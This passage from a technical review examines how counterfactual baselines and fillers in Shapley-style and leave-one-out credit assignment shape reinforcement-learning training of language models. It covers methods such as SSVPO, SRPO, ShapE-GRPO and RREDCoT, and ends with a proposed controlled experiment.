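In the last row, the steps are credited in the order they happened. After the first mistake, the chance of failure rises from 9% to 30%, and after the second it rises to 100%. These credits also add up to the right total, so Shapley values aren't the only way to avoid double-counting blame.

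An equal split is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what went wrong. In training, however, it ignores the order of the choices, as it did with the repeated point. This makes the penalty for the first mistake more than twice as large as it should be and the penalty for the second about a third too small.

When the agent runs forward from a replaced early step, it also chooses every later step again, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference.

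### Checks that rarely change the answer

Reasoning steps are also actions. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains and measures what each step adds. Training uses these credits, and uses the steps with zero credit to shorten solutions. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and token reductions of up to 18.1% across seven benchmarks. The comparison methods included GRPO and VinePPO.

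Many steps with zero credit are probably padding. But a check that finds no mistake can also get zero. Placed after a correct calculation, it leaves the answer unchanged, and placed before the calculation, it has nothing to check. (If it repeats the result, it may get some credit for that.)

Suppose a policy calculates correctly 90% of the time, and a check always catches and fixes a mistake. In 100 solutions, 90 checks change nothing and 10 turn a wrong answer into a right one, so checking raises accuracy by ten percentage points. A trainer who removed every step with zero credit would remove 90 of the 100 checks. The policy can't learn to keep only the useful ones, because it doesn't know beforehand which calculations are wrong.

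The removal causes the damage, because a zero by itself can be harmless. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) uses sampled continuations to estimate the ideal order-of-writing credit, which is the change in the policy's average reward. A check that finds nothing also gets zero under this method, but a zero does not change the step's probability, and the ten useful checks raise it. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports that in VinePPO's tests most reasoning tokens had no effect on the chance of solving the problem, so the distinction between a zero and a removal could apply to much of a solution.

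If a trainer instead subtracts a small amount c for each step with zero credit, checking still increases reward on average as long as 0.1 exceeds 0.9c, which means c must be below about 0.11. If the policy makes a mistake only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.01, so a smaller penalty is enough to train a more accurate policy to stop checking.

Counterfactual simulation with the current policy as the baseline also weakens the signal. The ten useful checks all follow a wrong calculation. If the calculation can go wrong in only one way, the baseline would repeat that mistake only 10% of the time. The rule from the two-step game then multiplies each check's effect by (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so the average benefit falls from 0.1 to 0.055.

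SSVPO reports higher accuracy, which suggests that shortening did no overall harm on its benchmarks. Shortening could still have removed useful checks if gains elsewhere offset the loss.

### Going back to an earlier point

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) avoid scoring sets of steps in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. They return to an earlier point in a failed solution and let the current policy write four new endings. They then weight the endings within this group as GRPO does, without using them to update the shared opening.

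The method replaces an ending with another ending that the same policy wrote after the same text. A program checks complete solutions, so there are no gaps to fill, and a choice can't change the credit of anything before it. But all the tokens within one ending get the same weight, so the method is coarser than Shapley credits.

The trainer must still choose which step to restart from. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random, while Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) uses the policy to find its first mistake and restarts just before it. Samanta and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO did best on seven benchmarks with one model and six with the other, while RRPO was comparable to GRPO. With the smaller model, SRPO scored 54.5% on physics questions and RRPO 33.9%, but RRPO's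 three runs varied widely, and RRPO did slightly better on the olympiad problems used for training. On programming problems, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as RRPO or GRPO.

Both methods use the same policy and the same program to check answers, so changing the baseline alone changed what the policy learned.

Samanta and colleagues found that about half of SRPO's restarts on programming problems came before the first mistake, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the mistake was still in the text. They conclude that locating mistakes more accurately would help.

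The comparison could come out differently for checking steps. A policy restarted before a wrong calculation can redo it, and so learns to avoid the mistake. If the restart comes afterward, the policy can succeed only by detecting the mistake, so the reward goes directly to checking. These later restarts produce fewer successes, but they may be where a policy learns to catch its own errors.

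## Shared credit in candidate lists and teams of agents

Removing one film from a list of recommendations leaves a normal, shorter list, whereas blanking out a word damages the sentence. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide a list's reward among its items. The method needs no filler for a missing item, but it still needs a score for the empty list.

### A list worth its best item

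The user will pick one item, so Ai and colleagues set the list's reward to the rating of its best item. Ordinary GRPO gives every item that whole reward, and a poor suggestion next to a brilliant one gets as much as the brilliant one. To divide the reward, sort the K ratings from highest to lowest and set R₍K+1₎ = 0. The item in place j then gets

$$\phi_{(j)} = \sum_{k=j}^{K} \frac{R_{(k)}-R_{(k+1)}}{k}.$$

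If three items are rated 5, 4 and 3, they share the first 3 points equally because each is rated at least 3. The top two share the fourth point equally and the best item gets the fifth, so the credits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. If items are rated only right or wrong, the m right items share the reward equally.

ShapE-GRPO multiplies each credit by K to keep the rewards at their usual size, which gives 7.5, 4.5 and 3.0 here. It then subtracts the average list reward in the GRPO group and divides by the group's spread. Any reasoning outside the items gets the full list reward.

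Ai and colleagues argue that Shapley values suit lists better than text. The Shapley formula treats its units as an unordered set. Swapping two sentences can change what a response means, while the best item in a list stays the best wherever it appears. Each item also has its own rating, so any shorter list can be scored from the ratings of its items.

### When the user already has an alternative

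The formula follows the usual convention that an empty list is worth 0. But a user who gets no recommendation may already have something to watch. Suppose the user would rate that alternative 3.5. A set of items then scores 3.5 or its best rating, whichever is higher. The empty list scores 3.5, so the list of three adds only 1.5 points.

Suppose also that the average list reward in the group is 4.4 and that every list in the group beats the alternative. The average gain over the alternative is 0.9. The table gives the advantages before division by the spread, which is the same in both cases.

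| | Item rated 5 | Item rated 4 | Item rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled credit, empty list worth 0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Scaled credit, alternative worth 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Advantage, empty list worth 0 | +3.1 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Advantage, alternative worth 3.5 | +2.85 | −0.15 | −0.9 |

The advantages add up to 1.8 in both cases, but the advantage of the item rated 4 changes sign. If an empty list is worth 0, training favours safe runners-up, even though this user would choose the item rated 5, whereas the alternative favours only items that clearly improve on what the user already has. A runner-up can still be valuable if the ratings are uncertain or the first choice is unavailable, so neither convention is right for every product.

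An alternative worth 3 or less doesn't change the advantages, because it lowers all three scaled credits and the group average by the same amount. Adding a constant to every rating makes no difference for the same reason. Once the alternative is worth more than 3, the weakest item adds nothing and the runner-up can add less. The runner-up's advantage turns negative when the alternative is worth more than 3.2.

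A trainer who introduces an alternative has to measure the group average against that alternative too. If the average stayed at 4.4, even the best item would have a negative advantage, 3.75 − 4.4 = −0.65, although its list was better than average.

### A second national park

ShapE-GRPO weights the tokens of each item by that item's own credit. As with the repeated point, this ignores how a new item changes the credits of earlier ones. That omission is a problem for variety, one of the paper's main reasons for rewarding whole lists.

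Ai and colleagues give the example of a weekend trip near Seattle. Three national parks are popular but appeal to the same people, so replacing one with a tour of the Boeing factory makes it more likely that something on the list suits the user. To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of users want a park, 25% want the factory tour and 15% want neither. The policy has already suggested Mount Rainier and has one more item to add.

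| Second item | Chance that the list succeeds | Scaled credit, empty list worth 0 | Scaled credit, user already knows of a park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic National Park | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Boeing factory tour | 85% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With an empty list worth 0, the second park earns more than the factory tour, although it helps no one. Among park lovers, the second park gets half the credit that would otherwise go to Mount Rainier, while the tour gets full credit but only from the 25% of users who want it. If the baseline instead assumes that users already know of a park, a second one earns nothing and training favours the tour. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether this policy learns to vary its lists.

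Ordinary GRPO gives the second item the whole list's reward, which averages 0.60 for the park and 0.85 for the tour, so it favours the tour, though with more noise. Free-riding by poor items slows learning but doesn't by itself push it in the wrong direction. ShapE-GRPO keeps this correct signal for the reasoning before the list, so the policy could still learn to plan a varied list in that reasoning.

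### Results on four tasks

Ai and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write lists of four candidates. GPT-5.2 rated summaries of scientific papers from 0 to 1, a program tested code, and real Netflix ratings from 1 to 5 served as rewards for film recommendations. The winner-takes-all method in the table gives a reward to only the best item in each list.

| Task | Qwen3, GRPO | Qwen3, winner takes all | Qwen3, ShapE-GRPO | Llama 3.1, GRPO | Llama 3.1, ShapE-GRPO |
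|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.707 | 0.780 |
| Code | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 | 0.205 | 0.278 |
| Films, with viewing history | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 | 3.783 | 4.027 |
| Films, without history | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 | 3.783 | 4.071 |

ShapE-GRPO did best every time. On films with viewing history, it levelled off after about 160 training steps, compared with 240 for GRPO. So the bias against variety did not outweigh the benefits on these tasks. One likely benefit is that the policy learns which individual items are good, and this helps wherever they appear in the list.

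Ai and colleagues did not vary the baseline, which is the score of the empty list, so their winner-takes-all results come closest to testing it. If the user's alternative were as good as the second-best item, Shapley values would also give all the credit to the best item. Winner-takes-all did worse than GRPO on all four tasks, which suggests a very good alternative could make training worse. But winner-takes-all gives the winner its full rating rather than its gain over an alternative, so the comparison is only suggestive.

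Two details of the experiments make the numbers harder to interpret. First, according to the appendix, training used a single response per prompt. The method then sets the group average to 0, so the advantages are the scaled credits. The runner-up in the earlier example would get +4.5 or +0.75, which changes the strength of the signal but not its direction. Using a single response also makes GRPO a weak comparison method, because it has no other responses to compare with. Second, in the film task, a film the user never watched scores 0, so a film they watched and rated one star earns more than an unwatched film they might have loved.

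### Default actions in teams

Researchers who trained teams of agents faced the choice of a baseline before anyone used Shapley credits for language models. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe an earlier solution called difference rewards. Each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action:

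$$D^a = r(u^{-a}, u^a) - r(u^{-a}, c^a).$$

Here u^a is the agent's action, u^{-a} is the other agents' actions, which stay fixed, and c^a is the default action, which is a baseline in the attribution sense. Suppose the team earns 10 if the agent attacks, 7 if it retreats and 2 if it does nothing.

| What replaces the agent's action | Credit for attacking | Credit for retreating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
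| Doing nothing | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Retreating | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The agent's own policy, which attacks half the time | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The default can change the size and sign of a credit, but attacking always earns 3 more than retreating. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so it affects only the noise, as the critic's estimate does.

Foerster and colleagues note that a default action can be hard to choose and that the comparison usually requires extra simulations. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* also calls the choice problematic.

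*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a way around it, an older idea called aristocrat utility, which averages over the actions the agent's own policy might have taken. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, computes this average with a learned critic, so it needs neither a default action nor extra simulations. They tested it on small battles in the game StarCraft, where it clearly outperformed the other methods of its kind.

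### Removing an agent from a conversation

In a team of language models, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, so a trainer who removes a message also has to decide what happens to the replies. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward is as harmless as subtracting the result of a default action. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the method credits the Solver with a mixture of the team and solo results.

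Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this method raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1 to 2.2 points across four models. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the effect ranged from a 15-point gain to a 12.5-point loss. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, analyse what happens when a trainer deletes a message and reruns the later agents. Deletion leaves an empty message, which those agents would otherwise rarely or never see. This shifts the credits of all possible messages at that point by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But the shift differs between points, which distorts comparisons between agents. Their method, C3, replaces the message with others sampled from the current policy and continues the conversation from each. C3 beat a group-based comparison method by 8.28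 points on MATH500 over five runs when training a team of two agents.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), masks one worker's part of a finished run, keeps the other agents' interactions, and credits the worker with the resulting change in the final result. This is a leave-one-out credit, even though the paper uses Shapley's name for it. The planner, which assigns the work, gets the average of its workers' positive credits. If a planner sends two workers to find the same fact and both succeed, masking either one changes nothing, so both workers and the planner get zero credit. This part of the reward therefore discourages double-checking, although SHARP also rewards every agent for the team's success. On multi-step questions, accuracy was 47.0% without these credits and 50.8% with them.

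Other methods do not explicitly compare results with and without an agent. Zhang's survey describes LLM-MCA, which uses a language model to assess each agent's contribution from the whole conversation, and QLLM, which uses one to write a program that computes the credits.

### Sharing credit for a joint report

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the full Shapley formula to teams whose members are copies of one policy. The members search software documentation for contradictions, and the team's report combines all their claims. To score part of the team, the method drops the other members' claims. An empty team scores 0, which is natural because a report without claims contains no contradictions.

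One of the paper's examples has four contradictions to find. A true claim adds 0.25 to the team's score, and a false one subtracts 0.0625.

| Member | Claims | Paid for own success | Paid the team's score | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two true | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | One true, also found by member 1, and one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
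| Total | | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Rewarding each member for individual success counts the shared finding twice. Giving everyone the team's score rewards member 3 as much as the members who found something. Shapley credit splits the reward for the shared finding between the members who found it and penalizes each false claim only for the member who made it.

The training runs used a different score, F1, which combines the share of claims that are true (precision) with the share of contradictions found (recall). On new documents, teams of four had a precision of 33.3% before training. Training with Shapley credit raised it to 58.4%, but training on the team's score lowered it to 15.3% and rewarding individual success lowered it to 12.2%. Recall was also highest with Shapley credit, at 9.2%, up from 6.2% before training. The rewards in these runs also included a quarter of the team's score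 and passed some credit to members whose messages others had cited. In a related test, He and colleagues found that the Shapley shares alone produced about the same gain as the full method.

As with the second national park, a repeated finding still earns part of the credit, although it adds nothing to the report.

In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) divide a team's final reward across agents and time, with weights that add up to 1. They state that this preserves the best policies because it is a form of potential-based shaping. But the weights depend on the agents' actions and on how the run ends, so the argument has the same gap as the one for SCAR. Even if the total is correct, an agent may earn more for itself by doing something other than what is best for the team. Kapoor and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for their individual contributions can make them greedy.

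### When fair shares favour the worse option

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for a broad class of credit rules. In their model, a creator chooses one of several ways to produce a result, and a rule then divides the value of that result among everyone who contributed. Credits can't be negative. The theorem says that, when there are at least two options, no rule can have all four of these properties:

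- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the chosen option.
- Nullity: a person who adds nothing under any option gets nothing.
- Submodularity: overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when the rule considers them together. This is a weaker version of Shapley's linearity axiom.
- Incentive compatibility: whenever the creator can contribute something under at least one option, the option that pays her most is also one with the highest total value.

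The proof first shows that efficiency and submodularity prevent credit from depending on options the creator did not choose. It splits the value function into one part for the chosen option and another for the rest. The second part is worth nothing under the chosen option, so by efficiency it gives nobody any credit. Submodularity then implies that no one can get more credit from the whole function than from the first part. Since the totals are equal, everyone must get the same credit from both.

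Two options are then enough to produce the conflict. Suppose an engineer can either write a poor program alone, worth 0.01, or use a colleague's library, worth 1. The library's whole value comes from the colleague, so the engineer gets 0 for using it and 0.01 for the poor program. She therefore writes the poor program, which loses 99% of the possible value. She would make the same choice if the poor program were worth any smaller positive amount.

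Giving up one of the other properties removes the conflict.

| Rule | Engineer's credit for the poor program | Engineer's credit for the library | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.01 | 0 | Incentive compatibility |
| Equal split among all who contribute under some option | 0.005 | 0.5 | Submodularity |
| Difference reward, with the poor program as the default | 0 | 0.99 | Efficiency |

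Doron-Arad and Mossel propose the equal split as an example of a rule with the right incentive. The difference reward works because it doesn't have to add up to the total.

The theorem takes the scores as given, but Doron-Arad and Mossel note that counterfactuals may still help to define them, so the baseline can still matter. The example assumes that the library would be worth 1 even without the engineer. If nobody else would use it, the colleague's work alone scores 0, and the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5. The engineer then prefers the library, so her choice depends on what is assumed to happen in her absence.

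None of this applies directly to a single policy that receives all the credits. Such a policy would get 0.01 for the poor program and 1 for the library, so it would do best by choosing the library. But even when one policy makes all the choices, the conflict can return if training weights a choice by only some of the credits, as ShapE-GRPO does for each item and He and colleagues do for each team member.

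Mixing in the team's score helps, as it did with the museum caveat. With He and colleagues' weights for a team of two, and without the credit for citations, the engineer would get 0.25 for using the library and 0.0175 for writing the poor program. But if her own program were worth more than about 0.14, she would again earn more by writing it than by using a library worth 1.

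## Declaring the reference and testing its effect

The engineer's credit for using the library depends on an assumption about what would happen without her. Every credit in the earlier examples depends on a similar assumption, which papers don't always state. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models proposes a definition that makes these assumptions explicit and a form for reporting them.

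### Credit as a stated comparison

Zhang defines credit as the difference in reward between two runs. In one, the policy takes the action a that it actually took. In the other, an action a′ from a reference distribution replaces it:

$$\Delta_u(q_u;\rho)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a})-R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a'})\;\big|\;z_u^-,\ a'\sim q_u,\ \rho\bigr].$$

R(τ) is the reward for a run τ, q is the reference distribution, and z is the state just before unit u. Both runs must have the same z. ρ covers everything that happens afterwards: which policy continues, for how long, what scores the result, and whether the two runs share random events. Changing q or any part of ρ changes the quantity being measured, so two methods can both measure credit correctly and still disagree.

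The reference distribution q and the continuation policy ρ affect training differently. Let Q(a) denote the average reward when the run continues under ρ after action a. The credit is Q(a) minus the average of Q over q. That average is the same whichever action the policy chose, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, as with the critic's estimate. But changing ρ changes Q itself, which can reverse the update.

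The next table uses the earlier policy, which completes a hard method 80% of the time and guesses correctly 50% of the time. A weaker policy completes the same method 10% of the time.

| Reference action | Who finishes the run | Credit for the hard method | Credit for guessing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Current policy | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Either, half the time each | Current policy | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
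| Guessing | Weaker policy | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

This pattern doesn't hold for SCAR's blanks, because SCAR keeps the later text, which the policy generated conditioned on the original unit. The score SCAR subtracts therefore depends on the original choice, so changing the filler can change the direction of training. The pattern also doesn't hold if the trainer rescales the credits with softmax or discards their signs.

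Even when the reference can't change the direction, it affects the noise. Li, Lee and Bareinboim show that if the rewards of two runs each have variance σ² and their correlation is c, the difference between the rewards has variance 2σ²(1 − c). At c = 0.9, that variance is a tenth of what it would be for two independent runs.

### Restored and hidden states

Zhang proves that researchers can estimate this credit without bias if they return to the same state before a choice, try both actions, and continue both runs under the same ρ. Both actions must also have a consistent meaning in that state. Sharing random events between the runs can reduce noise in the estimate without changing the quantity being estimated.

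Returning to the same state is harder than it sounds. Feeding a language model its earlier text again may not exactly reproduce the original computation, which also depended on stored intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. For an agent, restoring those as well still wouldn't restore files or web pages. Zhang cites work by Nathaniel Matteson showing that re-feeding text can add noise to token credits, and recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure that noise.

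The result also doesn't determine which reference a trainer should choose. The museum caveat improved the response, but its credit of −0.20 is still exact when measured against blanks.

Zhang's second result shows that text records may not reveal even the sign of a credit. To make the abstract example concrete, suppose an agent can restart a server or wait. The server is stuck half the time, and the agent restarts it only then. It knows when to do so from a status light that the log doesn't record. Every run succeeds and earns 1. Two different worlds fit this log:

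| | Stuck: restart | Stuck: wait | Healthy: restart | Healthy: wait | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The log contains only stuck servers that the agent restarted and healthy ones that it left alone, and these cases earn a reward of 1 in both worlds. No method that uses only the text, action and outcome can tell the worlds apart. Researchers would have to restore the server and try the other action, or find a record of the status light.

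This problem mainly affects agents. When a reward model scores a single response, the prompt and response are its whole input, so no hidden state affects the score. In that case, the filler is the more serious problem.

### The CA-ID Card

Zhang's reporting form, the CA-ID Card, has six fields. The last column shows how one might fill it in for SCAR.

| Field | What researchers declare | Possible entry for SCAR |
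|---|---|---|
| Unit and estimand | The unit, the reference and the comparison | Tokens, phrases or sentences; blanks; Owen values with an empty score of 0 |
| Effective state | What the state contains, and whether they observed, matched or restored it | The prompt and the finished response, both fully visible |
| Intervention provenance | Whether they reran the process, used logs or relied on a model | The reward model scores altered texts; the policy writes nothing new |
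| Downstream protocol | Who continues, for how long, what scores the result and which random events the runs share | Other units stay or become blanks; one fixed reward model scores the text |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether the alternatives can occur, and how precise the estimate is | The policy would rarely write the blanked texts; reliability on them unknown |
| Optimization interface | How the credit enters training | Token rewards in PPO, mixed with the final reward by α |

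For the first field, researchers should show that their conclusions hold under other plausible units and references, which is the most important check for baselines. For the third field, Zhang recommends checking a low-compute approximation against a more exact method on some of the same cases. For SCAR, this could mean comparing blanks with replacements generated by the policy on a few hundred responses.

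The card has no explicit field for the empty score or the sum of the credits, although both can affect which response earns the most reward. A trainer can also fill in every field accurately and still use a poor reference. Zhang acknowledges that independent authors and reviewers have not yet tested the card. The survey also departs from its own definition when it suggests that SCAR's credits could serve as a gold standard for judging methods that use less compute. By that definition, they could be a standard only for credit relative to blanks.

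Zhang also checked what 42 papers on credit-assignment methods reported.

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives one reward per run | 40 |
| Experiment isolating the credit method | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for all methods | 19 |
| Extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21 |
| Variation across repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

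Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the other 27. Seven more papers repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much one policy's test results vary but not how much a new training run would change them. The 42 papers are not a random sample, but if many researchers don't repeat their training runs, they could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the filler. The audit doesn't count how many papers tested a second reference.

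### Averaging references or choosing one to fit

Averaging over several references protects against one odd filler, but the trainer still has to choose the weights. The museum caveat raises the score by 0.1, and its credit was −0.20, +0.30 or +0.10 depending on the filler. Weighting the three equally gives an average of 0.07, close to the right value. But if the first filler gets more than half the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the average turns negative.

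Averaging over fillers also can't remove an error they all share. If blanks, masks and deletion each give the second mention of a point a credit of ½, the average is still ½.

Watson proposes choosing a reference to fit the question, which works well for explanations. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why it wasn't higher, so their reference could contain only people with higher scores.

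This kind of selection can go wrong in a reward because it makes the reference depend on the outcome. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers that score 1, 0.9 and 0, and the trainer subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the answers that did worse. The best answer gets 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, while the second-best gets 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so training favours the second-best.

More specifically, a trainer needs to know which choice at a given point would lead to the best result if the current policy continued from there. The ideal order-of-writing credit measures this and avoids the errors in the caveat and repetition examples, but it requires generating new continuations and doesn't remove the reward model's own errors.

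### Equal totals in reasoning models

Return equivalence prevents the filler from changing the total reward. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that reason before answering. It splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, calculates the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and to a worked solution from the dataset. Each segment's share depends on how much it raises these probabilities, and that share multiplies GRPO's advantage. The method needs no blanks because it evaluates only the opening parts of real reasoning.

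On a 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five mathematics benchmarks, by 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points, and did 1.7 points worse on the fifth. It used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. But the worked solution is also a choice, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be meaningless for problems with several very different solutions, since a model may reason well towards one that isn't in the dataset.

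Ielanskyi and colleagues require the shares in a response to sum to 1, and say that two variants of GRPO, BNPO and DR-GRPO, change the best policy by breaking this rule. Ordinary GRPO divides each token's weight by the length of its response. They say that BNPO instead divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and DR-GRPO by the maximum number allowed.

The formula in *RREDCoT* uses each amount directly as the weight of its own token. The criticism would be correct if training instead added these amounts up as rewards, because longer responses would then get a larger total reward. With token weights, dividing them all by the same number doesn't change the direction of the ordinary update, but dividing by each response's own length can. The table shows two responses that both scored above the group average.

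| | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 1.0 | 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Weaker response | 0.6 | 200 | 0.0030 | 0.0006 |

Dividing each response by its own length gives the weaker response the larger weight. So when shares are used directly as weights, making them sum to 1 doesn't guarantee the right update.

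RREDCoT's shares may not sum to 1 either. In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divided each segment's raw value by the sum of the absolute values. If three segments have raw values of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2, the absolute values sum to 1, but the shares sum to 0.6. A smaller experiment used softmax, which makes the shares sum to 1.

Equal totals also don't prevent the errors in the caveat and repetition examples.

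Ielanskyi and colleagues also question whether attribution scores should be used to weight tokens at all. In their tests, leave-one-out scores correlated strongly with gradient size, so they argue that such weights would only repeat what gradient descent already does. RREDCoT's shares agreed more closely with estimates from sampled continuations. Their evidence for this argument is correlational and does not include policies trained with leave-one-out weights. The argument also concerns attributions that ignore the correct answer, whereas SCAR and P2T attribute a reward score, which already contains information about quality.

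### The direct evidence so far

Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared null tokens in P2T, but they used leave-one-out credits instead of Shapley values and measured only accuracy.

The papers on SCAR, φ-PPO, ShapE-GRPO and Koo and colleagues' method don't compare policies trained with different baselines, though other work on Shapley rewards may.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, don't vary a baseline either, but their design is a good model for such a test. They train agents that use a computer terminal. Their method, DepGPO, traces which commands wrote the files that the task's checking program later inspects, and which commands supplied information for them, then gives those commands more weight. When they compare DepGPO with GRPO, they keep the starting model, tasks, objective and optimisation settings the same, and the average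 weight per token stays at 1.

With a 9-billion-parameter model and one of the two training datasets, the success rate on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark was 11.1% for GRPO and 25.2% for DepGPO. When Li, Cai and colleagues gave full credit to every command that wrote something, whether or not it affected an inspected file, the rate was 18.7%. Redistributing a fixed amount of weight can therefore make a large difference. The published error ranges cover three rounds of evaluation, not repeated training, so they don't show how much of the difference would recur in a new training run.

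DepGPO also subtracts the lowest step credit in a run before rescaling the rest. If a trainer did this with Shapley credits, any amount the filler added equally to every credit would cancel out. The filler's unequal effects would remain, and the lowest step would always get a weight of zero.

### A controlled test of fillers

A direct test for Shapley rewards would train several policies, changing only the filler between runs. Every run would use the same starting model, frozen reward model, prompts, sentence boundaries, PPO settings, and numbers of responses and updates. Requests from the HH dataset would suit the test because a limit of 256 tokens leaves room for responses to change in length, caveats and repetition. Mathematics problems would show changes in checking steps.

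| Condition | How it works |
|---|---|
| Blanks | One blank replaces each missing token |
| Mask token | One mask token replaces each missing token |
| Deletion | The remaining sentences join up |
| Policy samples | A fill-in model, trained on the starting policy's responses and then frozen, writes the missing sentences |
| Single final reward | The last token gets the whole score |
| Uniform reward | Every token gets an equal share |

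The mask condition needs a reward model that has learned what the mask token means, and all the conditions would share that model. With one sampled replacement per set of sentences, the four fillers need the same number of reward-model scores. If policy samples do poorly, extra runs with several samples per set would show whether noise is the reason. The last two conditions need only one score per response, so extra runs could use the saved compute for more responses.

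The experiment should also separate the effect of the total reward from the effect of how it is divided among tokens. In the main version, the trainer would measure the empty score and add it to the last token's reward, so that every filler gives the same total. In a second version, the trainer would leave the empty score out. To check the code, the trainer could also weight every token by the full total instead of the reward-to-go. In the main version, all four fillers would then give identical weights, and runs with the same seed should produce the same policy apart from rounding.

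The researchers could make predictions before training. They would write pairs of responses that differ only in a caveat, a repeated point or a checking step. With G for the reward-to-go at the point where the responses diverge, the error in the training signal is

$$e=\bigl[G_{\text{with}}-G_{\text{without}}\bigr]-\bigl[R_{\text{with}}-R_{\text{without}}\bigr].$$

For the museum caveat, e was −0.30, +0.20 or 0, depending on the filler. If the filler has a real effect, policies should show more of a behaviour when trained with fillers that give it a higher e.

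| Outcome | What to measure on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Response length | Average number of tokens, and how often responses reach the limit |
| Caveats | How often they appear when needed and when not, at the start and at the end |
| Repetition | How often a sentence repeats an earlier point |
| Checking steps | How often the policy checks its work, and how many mistakes it catches |
| Quality | Score from a separate reward model trained on other preference data, plus blind human ratings |

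The number of seeds depends on how much repeated runs vary. To detect a difference d between two fillers with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, when runs have a standard deviation s, each filler needs about

$$n \approx 2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. For a three-point difference in accuracy, that means about four runs per filler if s is 1.5 points and 16 if s is 3 points. Comparing many pairs of fillers would require more.

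| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fillers differ by more than repeated runs do, in the predicted order, and again with another reward model | Strong evidence that the filler affects the policy |
| Length differs only when the trainer leaves out the empty score | The filler affects length through the total reward |
| The four fillers give similar policies, but all differ from the single final reward | Dense rewards matter, but the choice of filler doesn't |
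| Blanks and uniform rewards increase length or repetition equally | Splitting the score may be the cause, whatever the filler |
| Credits differ greatly, but every outcome stays within a small margin set in advance | Evidence against an important effect in this setting |
| Credits hardly differ between fillers | The experiment says little about fillers that do change the credits |

The confidence intervals would count as evidence against an effect only if they fit inside the margin. A difference that is not statistically significant could mean that the experiment had too few runs.
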